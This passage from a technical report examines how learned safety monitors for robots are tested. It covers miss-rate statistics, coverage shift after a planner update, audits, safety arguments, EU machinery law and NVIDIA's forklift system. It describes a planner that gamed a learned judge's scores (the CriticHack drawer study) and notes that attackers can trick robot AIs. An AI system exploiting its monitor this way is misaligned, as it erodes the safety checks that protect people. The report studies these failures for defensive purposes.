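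| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 40.8% | 0.082 | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors reject 40.8% of the images and catch about half of the errors. Rejecting the same share of images at random would catch about 41% of the errors. About 30% of all images are rejected even though they contain no error. Among the images that pass all three monitors, 17.7% still contain an error, compared with 20.2% of all images. Only the monitor of internal features did much better than chance, catching nearly twice as many errors as rejecting the same number of images at random would.

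Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because their combined safety gain is nearly the sum of the separate gains. But three monitors that rejected images at random, at the same rates, would show much the same pattern, since they would rarely reject the same images. These figures also don't capture one purpose of the position monitor, which is to reject a landing outside the approved range even if the software happens to find the runway. Dario and colleagues consider the availability too low for safety-critical use.

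In a further test with damaged images, the image-property monitor reached a residual hazard of zero on moderately blurred images because it rejected all of them, including the 58% that the software had processed correctly.

Beating random rejection is a low standard, so the test also needs to compare the monitor with a simple check that a builder could use instead. This might be a distance limit based on a depth camera, or a timer if the monitor watches whole runs. The check should reject the same share of actions as the monitor. For Safe-Guard, a comparison of this kind showed that the learned monitor was better at preventing falls but not contacts.

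The test should also include a perfect detector, which shows the best result possible with the chosen horizon and fallback. If many hazards remain even with that detector, the builder has to change the horizon or the fallback, because improving the detector's accuracy won't help.

### How many unsafe cases are enough

If the 60 unsafe actions in the opening example are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the monitor's conditional coverage is about 62% to 85%. Gao and colleagues recommend exact binomial intervals or the similar Wilson intervals for such figures, because the usual approximation is unreliable when a rate is close to 0 or 1.

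A monitor that misses nothing in a test may still have a substantial miss rate. If the true miss rate is $p$, the chance of no misses in $n$ independent unsafe trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound,

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n .$$

With no misses in 160 trials, the bound is 1.9%.

This holds only if the trials are independent. Suppose the 160 trials come from 40 scenes with four attempts each. A monitor that detects the hazard in one attempt will probably detect it in the other three, so the extra attempts add little information. Treating each scene as one trial gives a bound of 7.2%, almost four times as high. The true uncertainty may lie between the two bounds, but a test without misses gives no evidence of how similar the attempts are. Counting scenes is therefore the more cautious choice. Gao and colleagues warn that shared equipment, shared operators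 and continuous operation can also make robot trials dependent on each other.

The table shows how many independent unsafe cases a test must include to establish, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below a given limit.

| Limit on the miss rate | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |

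A lower confidence level requires fewer cases. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the same method to failure rates of learned controllers, gives about 45 runs without a failure as the number needed to show a failure rate of at most 5% at 90% confidence. The builder has to choose the number of cases in advance or use a method designed for repeated checks. Otherwise, someone could keep adding cases until the result looked good by chance.

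To compare two monitors, the builder should run both on the same unsafe cases and count the hazards that only one of them catches. If one monitor alone catches 12 and the other alone catches 4, two equally good monitors would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time by chance. Hazards that both catch or both miss don't help to decide which monitor is better, however many there are.

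The number of unsafe cases usually limits the claim. In the opening example, one in 150 actions the planner passes is unsafe, so collecting 3,000 unsafe ones at random would take about 450,000 passed actions. If the planner improved until only one in 100,000 was unsafe, collecting them would take 300 million. Searching for dangerous cases produces 3,000 much sooner, but a bound calculated from them applies only to the mixture of cases the search produced.

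## Testing the monitor again when the planner changes

A monitor's coverage depends on the planner and the setting, because they determine which unsafe actions reach the monitor. Suppose an update to the planner in the opening example cuts the unsafe actions it passes from 60 to 20, and the monitor misses 10 of the 20. The robot is safer, since it carries out 10 unsafe actions instead of 15. But the monitor's conditional coverage has fallen from 75% to 50%, although the monitor hasn't changed. It also raises about 45 false alarms for every genuine one, up from 10, so its alarms may no longer be worth acting on.

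### A better planner with failures that are harder to detect

Guan, Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in a simulation (*When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, 2026). A robot arm had to put a 4-centimetre cube in a tray 2 centimetres deep. A VLM, Qwen3.8-27B, received one picture of the final scene from a low camera in front of the tray and judged whether the robot had succeeded. The VLM, prompt, camera and threshold stayed the same throughout.

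The main failure of interest was a hover, in which the arm ends the attempt still holding the cube more than 6 millimetres above the tray floor. Hovers are harmless, but they show how a monitor's miss rate can change.

The planner was a simple program that randomly chose settings such as how far to lower the cube and whether to let go. It made 100 attempts in each round of training, and the researchers then refitted the distribution of settings to the attempts that the simulator had confirmed as successes. Training didn't use the VLM's verdicts, so the planner can't have learned to exploit the VLM's mistakes. The table gives averages over 20 random seeds, with 10,000 attempts per column.

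| | Untrained | Refitted to all attempts | Trained on successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 66.8% | 66.7% | 97.0% |
| Hovers | 15.9% | 17.6% | 1.8% |
| Share of hovers that the VLM accepts | 31.1% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
| Share of hovers below the rim | 31.3% | 45.7% | 52.6% |
| Accepted hovers, as a share of all attempts | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.9% |

Let $b$ be the share of attempts that end in a hover, and $c$ the share of hovers that the VLM accepts. The share of attempts that end in an accepted hover is then

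$$m=b\,c.$$

The untrained planner produced 1,592 hovers and the VLM accepted 497, so $m=0.159\times0.312=5.0\%$. After training there were 175 hovers and the VLM accepted 86, so $m=0.0175\times0.491=0.86\%$. (The table gives 50.0% instead of 49.1% because it averages the percentages of the 20 seeds.) Hovers fell by a factor of nine, but the VLM was 1.6 times as likely to accept each one, so accepted hovers fell by a factor of less than six. A builder who assumed the old miss rate still applied would have expected 55 accepted hovers instead of 86.

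Guan and colleagues call this coverage shift. The VLM gives the same answers to the same pictures as before, but it receives a different mixture of failures. Here the difference is mostly in the height of the cube. If $s$ is the share of hovers below the rim, then

$$c=s\,a_{\text{below}}+(1-s)\,a_{\text{above}},$$

where the two $a$'s are the VLM's acceptance rates below and above the rim. For the untrained planner these were 86% and 6%. If they had stayed the same while the share below the rim rose to 52%, the VLM would have accepted 48% of the hovers, which is close to the 49% that it did accept.

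In a separate test of the effect of height, the arm held the cube at set heights above and below the rim in 40 scenes. The VLM accepted 148 of the 160 hovers below the rim and none of the 160 above it. From the front, the rim can hide the gap under a low cube. When Guan and colleagues gave the VLM pictures of the low hovers from directly overhead, it accepted none, but from an oblique angle it accepted all 160. These errors therefore depend on the camera angle as well as the VLM.

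In an earlier test with the front camera, this VLM had rejected every failure, but all the hovers in that test were above the rim. Repeating the test after training would have given the same reassuring result, because neither the VLM nor the test pictures had changed.

The middle column of the table shows how much of the shift came from refitting alone. When the researchers refitted the settings to all attempts, good and bad, the success rate stayed the same, but the share of hovers that the VLM accepted rose by 10 percentage points. Training on successes added another 9 points, so more than half of the increase did not come from learning the task. The untrained planner chose heights evenly between 4 and 50 millimetres, while the fitted distribution favoured lower ones.

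The rest may come from a quirk of the program. It always kept at least a 2% chance of not letting go, and it used the same range of heights whether or not it let go. Learning to release the cube lower could therefore also have lowered the remaining hovers. A neural network might not have this link between the heights, and Guan and colleagues haven't tested whether the effect disappears without it. The main result comes from one VLM, one task and one camera position, so it shows that coverage can fall as a planner improves, but not that it usually does.

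### Training the planner with its own monitor

Wrongly accepted failures became rarer in the tray experiment, but they can become more common if the planner trains on the judge's scores. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening with Robometer, a model that scores robot videos. Training a planner on Robometer's scores to open the middle drawer of a cabinet raised its success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts that failed because the robot opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own record of success raised the success rate by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged.

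The problem also occurred on a real arm. It went to the wrong drawer in 24% of trials after training with Robometer, compared with 10% after training on the simulator's record and 8% before either kind of training.

Robometer had looked accurate before the planner was trained. It separated the untrained planner's successes from its failures with an AUROC of 0.85, but the AUROC was only 0.54 when the failures were limited to attempts at the wrong drawer. Wrong-drawer attempts made up about 17% of the failures, so they had little effect on the overall figure. Most other failures made little progress and scored low, so training replaced them with higher-scoring attempts, including ones at the wrong drawer.

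Guan and colleagues also let VLMs choose the training examples, and found that the pattern of a VLM's mistakes can matter more than their number. In the worst of eight settings, the trained planner left the cube behind the tray in 15.4% of attempts. When the researchers shuffled the VLM's mistakes among the attempts in each round, keeping their number the same, the rate fell to 1.2%. The effect was clear in four of the eight settings. A builder who has used a monitor to train the planner needs a different source of labels to test it.

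### Signals that work for one planner and fail for another

Replacing the planner with a different type can make a useful signal worthless. In *How VLAs Fail Differently*, Gupta (2026) tested this on three planners with SafeContract, a tool that reads only the planner's commands. VQ-BeT builds its motion from a learned set of discrete movements, Diffusion Policy gradually refines random noise into a motion, and ACT predicts a sequence of several actions at once. VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy pushed a block in a flat simulated scene, while ACT controlled two simulated arms that handed over a cube. The table gives each signal's AUROC for predicting task failure.

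| Signal | VQ-BeT | Diffusion Policy | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the commands reverse direction | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Violations of a speed limit | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

VQ-BeT's commands jump from one stored movement to another, and its failures are jerky. Diffusion Policy tends to fail smoothly, so a jerk alarm that works well on VQ-BeT is no better than guessing on Diffusion Policy.

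Gupta's claim that the reversal rate is a universal predictor of failure rests on only 100 simulated runs each for VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy and 50 for ACT. ACT was also tested on a different task, which may explain part of its difference from the others. Each signal summarises a whole run, so the results don't show whether an alarm would come in time. They also don't justify removing a speed limit, which reduces the force of a collision whether or not speed predicts task failure.

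Updating the planner can also change the internal features that some monitors read. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) replayed 434 recorded runs of four VLAs on real arms, switching to another task or version of the VLA partway through. The average AUROC of a monitor trained before the switch fell from 0.62 to 0.54, though for π0 the monitor was equally weak before and after. A new threshold can't repair this drop, because it changes how many runs the monitor flags but not how it ranks them. Most switches changed both the task and the VLA's weights, so the study can't separate their effects.

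Jadhav and colleagues also built a monitor that keeps learning from whether each run succeeds. In the first 10 runs after the planner changed, it did no better than the fixed monitor, with an AUROC of 0.53 for both. In runs 21 to 30 it reached 0.71, compared with 0.51 for the fixed monitor. Learning helps, but only after a period in which the robot has almost no useful monitoring. Before the change, the learning monitor did worse than the fixed one, with an AUROC of 0.56 compared with 0.62. And since it changes after every run, earlier tests were run on a slightly different monitor from the one in use.

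Some methods do transfer between planners. The attention monitor that Darwish and colleagues built detected most failures on all four of their VLAs under one rule. But a builder has to test a method on each new planner to find out whether it transfers.

### Which changes call for a new test

Changes outside the planner can also invalidate old results. Wang and colleagues list the effects of replacing parts of a system with a world model, and *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) adds changes to cameras, firmware and workplace layout. The table combines their examples with those above.

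| Change | What may no longer hold |
|---|---|
| Planner's weights or type | The mixture of unsafe actions, and the signals that reveal them |
| Encoder | Thresholds for any monitor that reads its features |
| World model | Predicted outcomes and uncertainty limits |
| Costs or rewards used for planning | The ranking of plans, and so which actions the planner selects |
| Camera, lighting or layout | Which hazards the monitor can detect |
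| Gripper or other hardware | What happens when the robot carries out the same command |
| Computer, firmware or other software | Response times |
| Monitor's model, prompt or threshold | Coverage and false-alarm rate |

Hwang, Seo and Won (2026), in *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints*, changed the gripper's appearance and physics separately in simulation. Changes in the wrist camera's image features were useful for ranking the visual risk, but they did not reveal failures caused by the physics. A monitor that looks for unfamiliar images could also miss such failures when a robot gets a new gripper.

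Small software changes can also matter. Many planners output commands on a normalised scale, and *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that updating this scale changes what a given number means. A motion limit written in the old units then needs checking again. The paper recommends recording the component versions used in each test and marking the test as out of date when any of them changes.

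### Retesting in stages

The builder can begin by running the new system on a fixed set of old cases. This takes little effort and finds hazards that the previous version handled and the new one doesn't, even when the average result has improved. But the tray experiment shows that a fixed set of old cases can't reveal a new mixture of failures.

The next test therefore uses the new planner's own proposals, labelled in simulation as before. The builder should report $b$, $c$ and $m$ for each kind of hazard. If the planner now produces few unsafe actions, $c$ will be very uncertain, so Guan and colleagues recommend adding probes near the boundary between success and failure. For the tray, these probes hold the cube at many heights, including just below the rim. For a mobile robot, they could place a person at different distances and partly behind furniture.

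The monitor can then run on the real robot, recording its verdicts without the power to stop actions. The builder sees how every flagged action turns out and can count the false alarms. Jadhav and colleagues handled alarms this way in their replays. But the robot also carries out the unsafe actions that the monitor flags, so in the opening example it would carry out 60 unsafe actions instead of 15. This stage therefore needs other safeguards, such as a tested speed limit, harmless objects and a barrier that keeps people out of reach. If an older monitor already protects people, it should keep its power to stop actions while the new one runs beside it.

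*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) recommends logging proposed and executed actions separately, because frequent corrections can hide an unsafe planner. It also warns against raising an alarm threshold just to reduce interruptions, because doing so can hide declining safety.

A monitor without authority to intervene never triggers a stop or a retry, so the builder still has to give it that authority and test it together with the planner and fallback. Wang and colleagues recommend a gradual release if those tests go well, with a saved version to return to, although restoring old software won't undo a change of gripper.

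### Auditing the actions that the monitor passes

Once the monitor has authority, the builder can still check for misses, because the robot carries out every action that the monitor passes. In the opening example, 15 of the 8,508 passed actions are unsafe. If someone reviews 500 passed actions at random, the chance of finding no unsafe ones is

$$\left(1-\frac{15}{8{,}508}\right)^{500}\approx41\%.$$

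An audit of this size that finds no unsafe actions is weak evidence. The bound used for tests without misses shows, with 95% confidence, only that the risk after a pass is below 0.60%. The risk without a monitor would be 0.67%, so the audit barely shows that the monitor reduces the risk. The builder would need to review about 1,700 actions to have a 95% chance of finding an unsafe one.

Targeted sampling makes better use of the reviewer's time. Suppose a rough risk score, perhaps from a depth camera, marks a tenth of the passed actions as suspicious, and that tenth contains 10 of the 15 unsafe ones. The reviewer checks 250 actions from each group:

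| | Passed actions | Unsafe | Reviewed | Unsafe actions found, on average | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 851 | 10 | 250 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Ordinary | 7,657 | 5 | 250 | 0.2 | 30.6 |

The chance of finding no unsafe actions falls from 41% to about 4%. The variance of the overall risk estimate, which has to use the weights, falls by only about a quarter, because each unsafe action found in the ordinary group counts as 31. The variance would have fallen by 70% if the score had marked 14 of the 15 unsafe actions.

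Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) combine both ideas in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*. They divide the cases into groups, sample each group in proportion to its size, and favour high-risk cases within each group. On 342,035 decisions by a classifier with an error rate of 0.44%, 500 labels chosen this way were as useful as about 3,200 random ones. A poor risk score can undo the benefit. On a small breast cancer dataset, sampling by risk score alone did slightly worse than random sampling, but adding the groups corrected this.

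The risk score should come from something other than the monitor. In the tray experiment, the VLM rated most of the low hovers as successes, so its own score would rarely have flagged them. A person looking at the same front view might also miss the gap, but an overhead picture would probably show it.

Audits, like tests, have to sample the actions the planner selects. In *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026), a study of automated design, a conformal limit that held for random candidates failed in up to 99% of deployments for the candidate the search selected.

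The count of audited actions has to restart from zero after each planner update. A team that updates its planner every week and reviews 500 random actions a week will never reach 1,700 for any version.

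## Arguing from test results to permission to operate

Someone, perhaps a site's safety manager or an outside inspector, has to decide whether a robot may work near people, and even a well-measured miss rate isn't enough on its own. They need a safety argument, which sets out how safe the robot is supposed to be, the evidence for that claim, and the assumptions that connect the two.

### A safety argument for one robot

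Suppose a wheeled robot carries boxes through a warehouse where people walk about. A learned planner chooses its movements. A simple check stops the robot when a depth sensor measures something too close, and a VLM looks for other hazards, such as a leaking box. The site will accept at most one collision injury in 100,000 hours of operation. The injury rate per hour is

$$\lambda\,\big[m+(1-m)f\big]\,h,$$

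where $\lambda$ is how often per hour the planner puts the robot on course to hit someone, $m$ is the share of these cases that the depth check misses, $f$ is the share of alarms after which the robot fails to stop in time, and $h$ is the share of collisions that injure.

In 1,000 supervised hours, the planner set a collision course 80 times, so $\lambda$ is below 0.1 per hour with 95% confidence. The depth check missed none of 300 independent cases, and the robot stopped in time in all of 300 triggered stops, so $m$ and $f$ are each below 1%, also with 95% confidence. All three limits hold together with at least 85% confidence. Within these limits, the collision rate could still be as high as 0.1 × (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.002 per hour, or one collision in 500 hours.

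The robot meets the site's limit only if no more than one collision in 200 injures anyone. Tests of the monitor can't show this, so the evidence has to come from the robot's weight, padding and top speed, and from measuring how hard it hits a test dummy. To rely on the depth check and the brakes alone, the builder would need to run about 60,000 trials of each without a failure.

| Part of the argument | For this robot | What a benchmark score leaves open |
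|---|---|---|
| Claim | At most one collision injury in 100,000 hours, in this warehouse, with these software versions | Whether this risk is acceptable |
| Hazards covered | Driving into a person | Whether the list is complete |
| Monitor evidence | No misses in 300 cases that the planner had passed | The miss rate with another planner or building |
| Fallback evidence | 300 stops in time, with a full load and on wet floors | Whether the robot stops after an alarm |
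| Assumptions | Nobody runs, and staff keep the sensor clean | Whether people behave as assumed |
| Remaining risk | Up to one collision in 500 hours, nearly all harmless | How badly a collision hurts |

The assumptions need as much scrutiny as the test results. With the braking figures used earlier, a robot moving at 1 metre per second needs 1.80 metres to stop for someone walking towards it, but 4.10 metres for someone running at 3 metres per second. If the warehouse has blind corners, the assumption that nobody runs may matter more than the monitor's miss rate.

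The argument would still hold if the VLM detected nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.5's results on CAPSafe and GuardianBench were so different that neither score is much evidence of how well it would detect leaking boxes in this warehouse. The site deals with leaks by letting the robot carry only sealed boxes from an approved list. The VLM can still run, since it may prevent some accidents.

The assessor can also grant a limited permission. If nobody has measured the collision forces yet, the assessor could restrict the robot to aisles closed to people, where $\lambda$ is close to zero whatever the planner does. The assessor should also specify what would end the permission, such as a new version of the planner.

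### What the law and the standards require

EU law may require an outside assessor. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which applies from 20 January 2027, covers robots as machinery but excludes cars and aircraft. Manufacturers may assess most machinery themselves. They may not do so for a safety component that uses machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", or for a system of this kind built into a machine. An independent organisation, called a notified body, must then examine the design, the manufacturer's quality system or the individual machine. The maker of a conventional device for detecting people can still assess it alone by following official standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

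A learned monitor can therefore qualify, but only with an outside assessment. A builder might still need that assessment even after assigning the safety function to a conventional sensor and calling the VLM an extra. The law defines a safety function as one that reduces a risk and whose failure could increase that risk, so a VLM that prevents accidents might meet the definition even if the safety argument does not rely on it.

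It is also unclear whether a model that stops learning before its release counts as "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that it may, because behaviour that evolved during training appears in operation. On that reading, most machine-learning components with a safety function need outside assessment. The term could instead cover only systems that keep changing in use. The European Commission plans to publish a guide in the last quarter of 2026, but IBF Solutions, a consultancy, lists only draft chapters so far. Until the guide is out, a builder with a frozen VLM would be wise to plan for the assessment.

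The Regulation sets no maximum miss rate. Several of its design rules do affect how a builder can construct a monitor:

- A machine may not change its own settings or rules, even while learning, if the change could be dangerous. A monitor that keeps learning after each run would have trouble meeting this rule.
- Protective devices must remain fully effective or give a stop command. If a VLM serves as one and fails to answer in time, the robot has to stop.
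- Nothing that the machine holds may fall, which rules out opening the gripper as a general response to alarms.
- Self-evolving machines with some autonomy must be able to record data on the decisions of their safety software, and the manufacturer must keep the data for a year. Logs of the safety software's versions must cover five years.

In July 2026, the European Union decided that its AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI would not apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a manufacturer should then need one assessment instead of two. Until these more specific requirements apply, notified bodies will have to judge learned monitors mainly by the general rules.

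Technical standards accept both the use of AI inside a safety function and the use of a conventional safety function to guard equipment that AI controls. The technical report TR 5469 (ISO/IEC, 2024) describes methods for both. It contains guidance, while its successor, TS 22440, will set requirements. In May 2026, DIN, the German standards body, still listed the first part of TS 22440 as a project. According to BSI, the British standards body, the new document also covers how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system.

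Other standards vary in how easily a learned monitor can meet them. ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, revised in 2025, requires a stated level of reliability for safety functions such as a protective stop. The levels come from general standards for functional safety, so whether a learned monitor can qualify depends largely on documents like TS 22440. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, allows learned components and requires a safety case, which is a fuller version of the argument above. ASTM F3269, the aviation standard for run-time assurance, is the hardest to satisfy because a learned monitor would need the same kind of development evidence that the planner lacks.

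### The dispute over where safety should come from

Researchers and safety specialists disagree about how much a robot's safety should depend on a separate monitor, and about whether that monitor may be a learned model.

Some researchers want to train safety into the planner. A monitor can block an unsafe action, but *SafeDojo* (2026) points out that blocking actions at run time does not train the planner to avoid future harm. SafeVLA trains the planner by penalising unsafe behaviour. *ShieldVLA* (2026) estimates the situations in which the robot can still stay safe, much as a safety value function does. Its training rewards progress on the task when the robot is safe and teaches the robot to recover when it is near danger. Across five benchmarks, this reduced the safety cost by 57% on average and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points compared with SafeVLA, so safer training need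 not make a robot less useful.

Training reduces unsafe behaviour but does not rule it out. *VLSA* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning usually treats safety as a soft objective, so nothing enforces a limit while the robot runs. ShieldVLA takes its safety labels from a VLM. If a builder also uses that VLM as the monitor, the monitor may miss the hazards that the VLM failed to label in training.

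Combining training with monitoring can leave fewer unsafe actions than either does alone. In the opening example, the planner passes 60 unsafe actions. Training that cut these by 57% would leave about 26, and the monitor alone leaves 15. Using both would leave 6 or 7 if the monitor's conditional coverage stayed at 75%, or 13 if the remaining hazards were harder to detect and coverage fell to 50%.

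Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue for separate monitors in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They argue that even a well-trained model will sometimes fail in unfamiliar situations, and that nothing then checks its decision before it reaches the motors. They propose two gates that the planner can't bypass: a decision gate that rejects inappropriate plans and an action gate that limits the motor commands. Both gates are needed because a collision filter can't tell when handing someone a knife is dangerous, and a language model that can tell is too slow to prevent a collision.

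The gates also have to work together. In one example from Kim, Chen and colleagues, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. If the decision gate simply forbids hot objects near children, the robot stops with the pan still in its gripper. They propose that the monitor instead turn the hazard into a distance that the action gate can enforce, such as 1 metre for a hot pan rather than 0.3 metres for an ordinary object. The robot then slows down, goes around the child and puts the pan down farther away.

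This example is hypothetical, and the paper has no experiment comparing the proposed design with others. It gives good reasons to think that each alternative has gaps, but doesn't prove that two gates together close them. Kim, Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that a gate built on a large pretrained model may share the planner's mistakes, and they call for ways to measure this. Conditional coverage is one such measure.

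They also suggest that planners learn not to propose actions that the gates keep rejecting. This would reduce interruptions, but as in the drawer experiment, it could also produce more of the failures that a learned gate accepts.

In *Beyond alignment* (*Science Robotics*, 2026), Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues argue that robots need several layers of protection that take context into account, because attackers can trick AI-controlled robots into unsafe actions. In their earlier work on RoboGuard, Ravichandran and colleagues argued that training is not enough because existing methods for making models safe focus on the text they produce, while the danger of a robot's action depends on where it happens. RoboGuard's results support both sides of the dispute, since it stopped nearly all attacks in its designers' tests but did much worse in another group's tests.

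Others would keep AI out of the safety function altogether. Michael Bearman takes this position in EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026), though he accepts that AI can make warehouses more efficient. The best argument for this position is that a simple speed or distance limit, unlike a VLM, might have no design faults. But a distance limit treats a pan of boiling water like an empty one, so without a learned monitor the hazard can go unmonitored.

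A compromise is to write the rules by hand and put them in the last layer before the motors. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) reports that such a layer kept several types of robot model within their limits with little effect on their tasks. But writing every rule can be a lot of work, and the paper suggests that VLMs could help write them. The final layer would still be simple, but a hazard that the VLM's rules left out would go unchecked.

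A builder can combine most of these proposals by training the planner for safety, adding a VLM and keeping a fixed speed limit. The harder disagreement is about what a learned monitor's test results can justify. A VLM that only adds stops is fairly easy to defend. A builder needs much stronger evidence to use a learned monitor as grounds for removing a fence, raising the speed limit or switching off another sensor.

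### A commercial system that switches off other protection

NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics, launched in June 2026, includes a design in which one safety system turns off another. Autonomous forklifts often slow to a crawl inside trailers because their onboard sensors mistake cargo and walls for obstacles. NVIDIA describes a system in which cameras on the building track people and forklifts. When a forklift is inside a trailer and the cameras detect nobody in the loading area, the system temporarily turns off the forklift's onboard safety functions, then turns them back on when a worker enters.

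A learned model detects the people, but a simple program on a separate processor makes the final decision. Another component checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and unfamiliar images, such as those taken in dim light. If it finds a problem, the forklift's own protection comes back on. This resembles Simplex, except that the simple program has to rely on the learned model to detect people.

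Turning off the onboard protection makes it much more dangerous for the cameras to miss someone. Suppose the cameras miss 1% of the workers who enter and the onboard sensors miss 0.1%, independently of each other. Together they would miss one worker in 100,000, but with the onboard protection off, the cameras would miss one in 100. The check for unfamiliar images would not help if the model overlooked a crouching worker in a clear picture. The system also discards reports that arrive too late, so a builder has to make sure that discarding a report of a worker's entry doesn't leave the protection off.

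NVIDIA's published safety figures mostly concern hardware and development processes. In its safety brief for the IGX Thor computer, NVIDIA describes the main chip's protection against random hardware failures as compatible with SIL 2, an international safety level, and the separate safety processor's protection as compatible with SIL 3. For a function that runs continuously, SIL 2 corresponds to less than one dangerous hardware failure per million hours. This limit doesn't cover cases where the detection model overlooks someone while the hardware is working perfectly.

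The technical description, the safety brief and NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* page give no miss rate or false-alarm rate for detecting people. They give no such rates for Digit either, a humanoid warehouse robot whose maker, Agility, is adding Halos to its own system for detecting people. NVIDIA offers a further safety document only under a confidentiality agreement.

Inspections don't fill this gap. The certification company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the concept for the forklift system, but this does not certify a finished installation. In June 2026, it was still inspecting the computer and software for certification readiness, according to CyberGuy's *Humanoid robots just got a workplace safety system*. NVIDIA runs an accredited laboratory that checks whether customers have integrated its components correctly, but a separate certification body makes the final decision.

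A warehouse operator could measure the cameras' miss rate before letting them switch off a forklift's own protection. During the test, the protection would stay on while the system recorded when it would have switched it off, and staff would compare this record with an independent count of people entering. At one loading dock with 20 entries a day, recording 3,000 entries would take 150 working days. If the entries were independent and the cameras missed none, the miss rate would be below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Repeated entries by the same few workers would provide less evidence. Even at a miss rate of 0.1%, the cameras would miss five people a year on average at a dock with 5,000 entries a year.
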